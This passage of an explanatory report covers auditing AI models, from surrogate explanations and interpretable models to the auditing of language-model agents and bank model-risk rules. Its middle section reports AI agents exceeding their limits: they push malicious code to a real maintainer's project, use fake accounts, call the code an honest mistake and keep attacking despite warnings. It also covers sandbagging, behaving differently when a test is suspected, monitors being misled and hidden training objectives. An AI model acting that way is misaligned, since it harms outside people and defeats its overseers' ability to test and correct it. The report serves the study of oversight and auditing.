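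They measured the problem on four datasets. For a network that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam, a surrogate tree's agreement with the network was 11.5 points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average, and LIME's was 21.4 points lower. On the other three datasets, the trees' shortfall was only about 1 point. The largest shortfalls tended to occur where the networks were least fair, which is where an auditor most needs an accurate surrogate. An auditor who has the network's answers for each group can avoid the problem by calculating the parity gap directly from those answers.

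A surrogate can also copy the decisions well and still give the wrong reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could have fitted well even if COMPAS used only those two.

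### How many queries explanations save

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how much explanations help an auditor find out whether a feature, such as sex, ever affects a decision. The auditor knows what kind of model the company uses, and the company answers each query with a decision and a truthful explanation.

For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough to show which features the model uses. The lender from earlier approves anyone whose income minus half their debt is at least 10. For an approved applicant with income 34 and debt 40, the nearest refusal in straight-line distance is at an income of about 30.8 and a debt of about 41.6. The changes of 3.2 and 1.6 are in the same proportion as the sizes of the weights, 1 and 0.5. A feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero.

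Local rules can be true and still give an auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a secret credit score cutoff, and the auditor learns that it approves a score of 700. The auditor can already infer that it approves higher scores, so a rule saying that it approves scores from 700 to 800 adds nothing. Yadav and colleagues find that, in the worst case, an auditor of a linear model needs about as many queries with such rules as without them. More typical rules, which cover a box around the applicant, cut the number of queries by more than half on a dataset about income.

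For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path to the leaf. If the feature the auditor is looking for isn't on that path, the auditor changes one of the values tested along it to explore another branch. In the worst case, this search takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the average was far lower in tests on trees of depth 15.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
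|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison makes the paths look somewhat better than they are. The procedure stops once the feature appears on a path, which doesn't prove that the feature ever changes a decision. An auditor would still need to find two applicants who differ only in that feature and get different decisions.

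The savings also depend on the company's honesty. Estimating a local rule's accuracy to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,000 queries at 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence, random testing takes about 300 pairs of applicants to detect a feature that matters in 1 percent of cases. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who suspect the rules are false to ignore them and test at random. Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, because the auditor can submit the changed application and see whether the decision flips. But proving that no smaller change would flip the decision is a robustness problem, which is difficult for large networks.

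### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants might try to check a company's explanations by pooling the ones they receive. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many explanations this would take. They treat each explanation as a region around one person plus a simple rule meant to describe how the model behaves in that region. Checking the rule requires knowing what the model decided for other people in the same region.

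The number of cases needed is therefore inversely proportional to the smallest region's share of the population. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a pool of 10,000 will almost certainly include nobody else from that region.

The region that an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In one constructed example, the population lies on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. A linear explanation for a certain point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover only a tiny part of the population. With 20 features, that part is less than a billionth of the population.

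Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in typical high-dimensional settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even being able to submit invented applicants would help, because an auditor who knew what realistic applicants looked like could generate cases inside the region where an explanation is supposed to hold. Local rules for tables with few features may cover enough people to be checked without this extra access. The analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because its scores don't come with such a region.

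### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She defines a black box as a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject.

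The first argument for using a simpler model is that an explanation can't match the complex model perfectly, because then it could replace the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and readers can't tell which ones. This is a strong objection to surrogates, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. A proven sufficient reason is exactly true of the model, even though it describes only one decision. However, such proofs are usually infeasible for large networks.

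Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. With well-prepared data and meaningful features, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. The best-known example is a model with three rules that predicts arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
3. anyone with more than three prior offences.

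On data from Broward County, Florida, the simpler model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But COMPAS is a weak example of a complex model. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against keeping models secret than against using neural networks.

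Other parts of the case concern how people use models. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to combine the two, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. An interpretable model can also lead to better data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. Readable curves similarly exposed errors in the pneumonia records.

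Theory also gives a reason to expect simple models to do well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, describes the "Rashomon effect", in which many models fit the same data about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world causes this effect, and that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. Loan repayment and reoffending are noisy because people with identical records can have different outcomes. The paper adds that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise.

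Finding a good simple model takes work. One method minimises the share of training examples the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must reduce that share by at least one percentage point to be worth including. This minimisation is computationally hard in general, though a specialised program found the three-rule model in under a minute. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack the staff to build such models, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

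Rudin proposes two possible requirements for companies. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### How much accuracy simple models lose

Many recent comparisons use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a modern additive model from Microsoft Research. The model that rediscovered the asthma effect in the pneumonia data was of the same kind, built from curves and charts.

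On ordinary tables of data, EBMs perform almost as well as the best complex models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC across 24 real datasets of 0.908 for the EBM and 0.909 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

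*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a study of heart disease screening, reports an AUC of 0.843 for the EBM and 0.844 for the best alternative, a large pretrained network called TabICL. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

Other results are less favourable to simple models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. *XNNTab* (2025) tested models on seven datasets and scored each from 0 to 1. Logistic regression was only 0.015 behind XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on one dataset, but 0.62 behind on another. Single decision trees trailed by 0.015 to 0.19. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive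 models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

The answer therefore depends on how simple the model has to be. An EBM usually loses little accuracy, but it may have thousands of terms, and a readable model isn't always easy to verify. If it has only single-feature curves, an auditor can find the lowest possible score by adding up the lowest point of each curve. If it also has charts for pairs of features, the dean's dormitory problem can return, as it did for trees with two tests.

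It is also hard to know in advance which simple model to try. Billa et al. tested seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer to train. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

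These results support Rudin's reporting requirement more clearly than the ban. Under a ban, a regulator would have to decide whether a difference of 0.001 or 0.017 counts as equal performance. A reporting requirement would at least show how much the complexity improves performance. A lender could also choose a complex model designed to be checked, such as an ensemble with widely spaced thresholds.

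The 2026 evaluation that showed a drawback to the additive model also offers some support for explaining black boxes. The researchers turned explanations into predictors that were, on average, almost as accurate as the black box, though this doesn't rule out large errors for a small group. They also found that reading the wrong field in LIME's output reverses every explanation. They now check for this by running LIME on a model whose behaviour they already know, which would be a sensible precaution for any auditor.

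### Images and language

For images and language, a simpler model is much less often an option. No scorecard or small decision tree can hold a conversation, and the networks that recognise objects in photographs have far more parameters than anyone could read. These tasks also often have a clear right answer, so they may have less of the noise that makes simple models competitive.

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey that Rudin co-wrote, reports that researchers have made image networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. These models are still deep neural networks, so an auditor might find their decisions easier to follow without being able to prove much more about them. Language models have no simple replacement, so the practical question is usually which explanations and tests to use.

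### Whether people catch the errors of a readable model

Another objection is that people may not make good use of a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group had no model. Each of the other four saw a model with either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. These four groups saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation differed. Participants practiced on ten apartments with known prices, then estimated the prices of twelve more.

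The last two apartments were traps. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not (p = 0.003). They also priced the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, less accurately. People with no model priced that apartment most accurately.

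The one benefit of visible weights was that people who saw them for the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice on normal apartments no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, and got the same result for the three-bathroom apartment. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, so they tested 800 more people and added a warning about it to some screens. People who saw the weights without the warning again corrected the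 model less, but those who also saw the warning did about as well as the others.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The experiments also tested people using a model rather than auditing one. The researchers designed the traps by reading the weights and noticing the value placed on bathrooms. An auditor could find the same fault that way, then require a warning for unusual cases or ask staff to record their own judgment first.

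### One audit of two models

In *An Audit Framework for Technical Assessment of Binary Classifiers*, Bhaumik and Dey (2023) applied the same 20 audit indicators to a simple model and a complex one. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on data from 1,338 people with US health insurance to predict claims above $6,000. The logistic regression had separate weights for each of four regions. The table gives some of the results.

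| Indicator | Random forest | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (ideal 1) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Ratio of favourable rates between groups (ideal 1) | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Difference in error rates between groups (ideal 0) | 0.14 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Difference in predicted probability for the same person in two regions (ideal 0) | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Tests of statistical assumptions | not applicable | problems found |
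| Feature effects to which SHAP gave the wrong sign | 0% | 3 to 9% |

The forest was more accurate and did better on most of the fairness measures. But those figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 67 people, or roughly 17 per region.

Five of the 20 indicators did not apply to the forest. Three tested statistical assumptions that a forest doesn't make. The fourth measured how much the output changes when the model's weights change slightly, and a forest has no weights of that kind. The fifth compared the probability implied by SHAP's scores with the one implied by the model's own feature contributions, which the forest doesn't provide for individual cases.

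The forest's perfect result for SHAP's signs also comes from a weaker test. For the logistic model, Bhaumik and Dey could compare SHAP's scores with the actual weights, one person at a time, and this exposed the wrong signs. For the forest, they had only an overall measure of each feature's importance, which is never negative and so can't show whether SHAP has the direction of an effect wrong. When they ran two versions of SHAP on the forest for the same two people, the versions disagreed about the size, order and sign of the effects. An auditor who only counted failed indicators would favour the forest partly because it was harder to test.

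## How are large language models and agents audited?

An auditor of a lender's model can write down both the possible inputs and the property to check. But a language model accepts any text, and what an agent does also depends on its tools and on any other agents it interacts with. The property to check is usually vague, such as "the agent stays within its instructions". So auditors have to work from tests and records, and much of what they need to know is how the developer trains its models, what it monitors and how it responds when something goes wrong.

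### A test that reached a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

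In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and guessed that the target got its software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then submitted malicious code to a project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model said this was an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

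A test that recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would have missed all of this. Some of the causes were also outside the model, where an auditor who studied only the weights could not have found them. The internet connection was open, and a mistake in some of the exercises put the intended solution off-limits.

Audit results for such systems also go out of date quickly. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026 and by September was comparing it with a successor, Mythos 5.1.

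### What tests can establish

A capability test gives the model tasks of known difficulty and counts how many it completes. Completing a task proves that the model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because a better prompt or more time might have led to success, or the model might have underperformed on purpose. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evidence of deliberate underperformance in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to its *A Science of Scheming*.

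Auditors are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of how well a model could sabotage AI research, and did better than the human comparison group. A score near the maximum gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, and Apollo became less confident that it knew the model's limits.

Harder tasks take a long time to prepare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days.

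Adversarial testing looks for bad behaviour instead of ability. The auditor builds a situation that tempts or pressures the model, and varies it until the model misbehaves. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations of this kind on models from six developers, including its own. A real case had already occurred, in which an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, to make the maintainer reconsider rejecting its code. Because the auditor is searching for failures, finding one shows that the model can behave that way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

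### Searching for a flaw nobody has described

Auditors can practise on a model in which someone else has planted a flaw. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The model did this by exploiting the graders' supposed errors, which were described in its training data. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

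Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. They could use interpretability tools on the weights to see which concepts were active during an odd answer, then search the training data for documents on the same subject. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

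One team's result is not enough to prove that black-box access is never sufficient. The exercise may also overstate how well searching training data works, because the data included documents that openly described the graders' errors. If a flaw arises by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent with a similar set of tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) broadened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help an agent that had to choose when to use them and interpret the output. An auditor therefore has to test the agent and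 its tools together.

### Replaying the attack

AISI used a simulated environment to investigate why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger. The experiment relied on the summary that an agent on a long task writes for itself when its full record becomes too long to keep. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the procedure:

1. Take the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code.
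2. Add up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer is a real person outside the exercise and that the internet is real.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program makes up the responses of websites and tools.
4. Separately, ask the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

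An auditor who only asked Mythos 5 questions would have given it a good report. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

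Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent too, although human programmers use such files all the time. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would presumably sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

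### Fewer attacks, more suspicion

AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations through Petri, an open-source auditing tool. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
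|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

The low figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only partly reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room.

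The fall among Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because the newer models wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at detecting when they are being audited, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall to better alignment.

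Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If those runs were a random sample of real use, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 percent. But suppose it recognised a test in 270 of the runs and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 30 runs would be evidence about its behaviour when it does not suspect a test, and 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. (The real limit is looser still, because the 300 runs repeat 100 scenarios three times each.)

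Auditors can't rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko), Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, describes an experiment that kept the tasks the same but changed who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

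UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. OpenAI reports that in o3 and later models, reasoning about the test situation increased during training meant to improve capabilities, so developers may increase such reasoning without intending to.

Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned being in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, and Apollo had only three days with it. Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" when Apollo asked whether it was in an evaluation.

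In 89 percent of AISI's runs, Astra correctly wrote that the tool results were fabricated. Such suspicion can also make a test exaggerate the danger, because a model might attack a website it believes is fake but leave a real one alone. AISI still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence. That seems right, because Mythos 5 also described real targets as simulated, and OpenAI has found signs of the same suspicion in 0.76 percent of its internal use of AI agents.

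XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may explain part of the fall, and Anthropic has some evidence for this. In a different incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Anthropic then found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In Anthropic's simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

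AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1 percent or less. The two organisations' results don't contradict each other, because they used different scenarios and counted different actions, but either result alone would give a very different impression of how safe these models are. An auditor could learn more by suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and checking whether the attacks return.

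### Reading the records

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by studying records of real use instead of staging tests. Diakopoulos distinguishes audits before deployment, which are especially necessary for rare or high-risk situations, from audits after deployment, which evaluate how a system has behaved. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past conversations don't help auditors anticipate new problems.

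Both kinds of audit need an efficient way to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and found a fourth incident in them while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

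The clean result depends on how well Claude can judge Claude's transcripts. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's arguments that its surroundings were simulated led the monitors to the same conclusion. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a way around the problem. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the incident on its own, without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. An auditor could similarly have one reviewer judge the model's actions and their results without seeing its explanations.

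Anthropic itself relied too heavily on its models' explanations of their own behavior. In July it said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic did not find a single cause in the records. Transcripts from training contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, so the exercises probably didn't reward it directly. The company's tests before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had given the model an exercise that had no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has now added such a test and expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

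### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside auditor who receives a finished model a few days before release can't examine most of these things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final versions could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can do damage inside a company long before their public release, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees.

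METR had already tried auditing companies rather than single models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down.

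METR disclosed that any company could have dropped out without the public learning of it. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. It also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgment.

Reviewing a developer's argument can be as useful as testing its model. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and judged the evidence inadequate. The case relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

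In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive closer, "employee-like access". The company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

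The first results on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research appeared in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and about fifteen interviews. METR received no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

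Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

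METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

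| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
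| Goodfire | problems that show up inside models during training | model internals |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

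Transluce has six weeks and takes no payment. It can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This leaves a large gap in the public report, since such models are a main reason to have embedded evaluators.

Several researchers called OpenAI's AI safety programme too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation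 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The assessors' own statements partly support the critics. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes the pilot and describes its access as "scoped". Von Arx made the complaint that NPR reported, while Apollo had described the restrictions. Still, Apollo had argued seven weeks earlier that meaningful testing requires the same access as employees, which the pilot does not provide. Mowshowitz considers the programme worthwhile but says it does not meet Altman's promise. He adds that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's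 researchers.

More access could make auditors less independent. Chiodo tells Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. Auditors probably couldn't get that access without spending a lot of time with the staff.

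Disclosure rules can at least help readers judge what an evaluator could see. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A list of refusals need not reveal secrets, and it would let outsiders compare how open companies are.

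## How do regulators match scrutiny to a model's complexity?

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies agreed to let them in. Banks have had less choice, because their supervisors have for years expected them to have important models checked by people who did not build them, which bankers call validation. The effort expected for each model depends partly on its complexity, but regulators mean different things by that word. Rules outside banking mostly sort models by their use or by the amount of computation used to train them.

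### Tiers in UK banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks should rate every model for materiality and complexity, and use the two ratings to put it in a tier.

The detailed text, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, bases materiality on size, such as the amount of money or number of customers involved, and on how much the model matters to the bank's decisions and solvency. Complexity depends on:

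- the nature and quality of the input data;
- the choice of method, including its assumptions;
- what it takes to implement the model correctly;
- how often or how widely the bank uses it.

For newer techniques, a bank may also consider whether the data are unstructured (social media posts, for example), how hard it is to predict what the model will do, how well someone could explain its workings in non-technical terms, and whether bias could be present.

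Predictability and ease of explanation are close to one everyday meaning of complexity, which is how hard a model is for a person to read. The list includes neither capacity nor the computing time needed to prove a property. It does include how widely a bank uses a model, which seems to belong under materiality instead. Under this list, a small decision tree that handles a million applications could get a higher complexity rating than the same tree handling ten.

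According to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), seven of the 26 responses to the draft called the section on model tiers too prescriptive. They suggested it considered too many factors, particularly for complexity, and could lead to tiering methods that were hard to understand. The PRA replied that more complex models are prone to greater uncertainty. It kept the complexity rating but let each bank choose the relevant factors, so two banks could reasonably put the same model in different tiers.

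Every model gets an independent review of its inputs, calculations and outputs, whatever its tier. Higher-tier models get a more extensive review and more frequent monitoring and revalidation, but the PRA gives no numbers for these. When banks set the tier, they should also consider weaknesses such as training data that don't represent their customers. Validators have to reassess the tier, which is sensible because the people who built a model have a reason to understate its complexity.

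### The US guidance of 2026

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main document until April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats complexity as one source of a model's "inherent risk", along with its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and limits in the data. It treats materiality separately, as a combination of the model's purpose and its exposure (how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions).

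Under SR 26-2, if a bank judges a model immaterial, even a very complex one, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. For other models, the rigour of testing should reflect both complexity and materiality. When examining a model's theory is impractical, SR 26-2 suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models.

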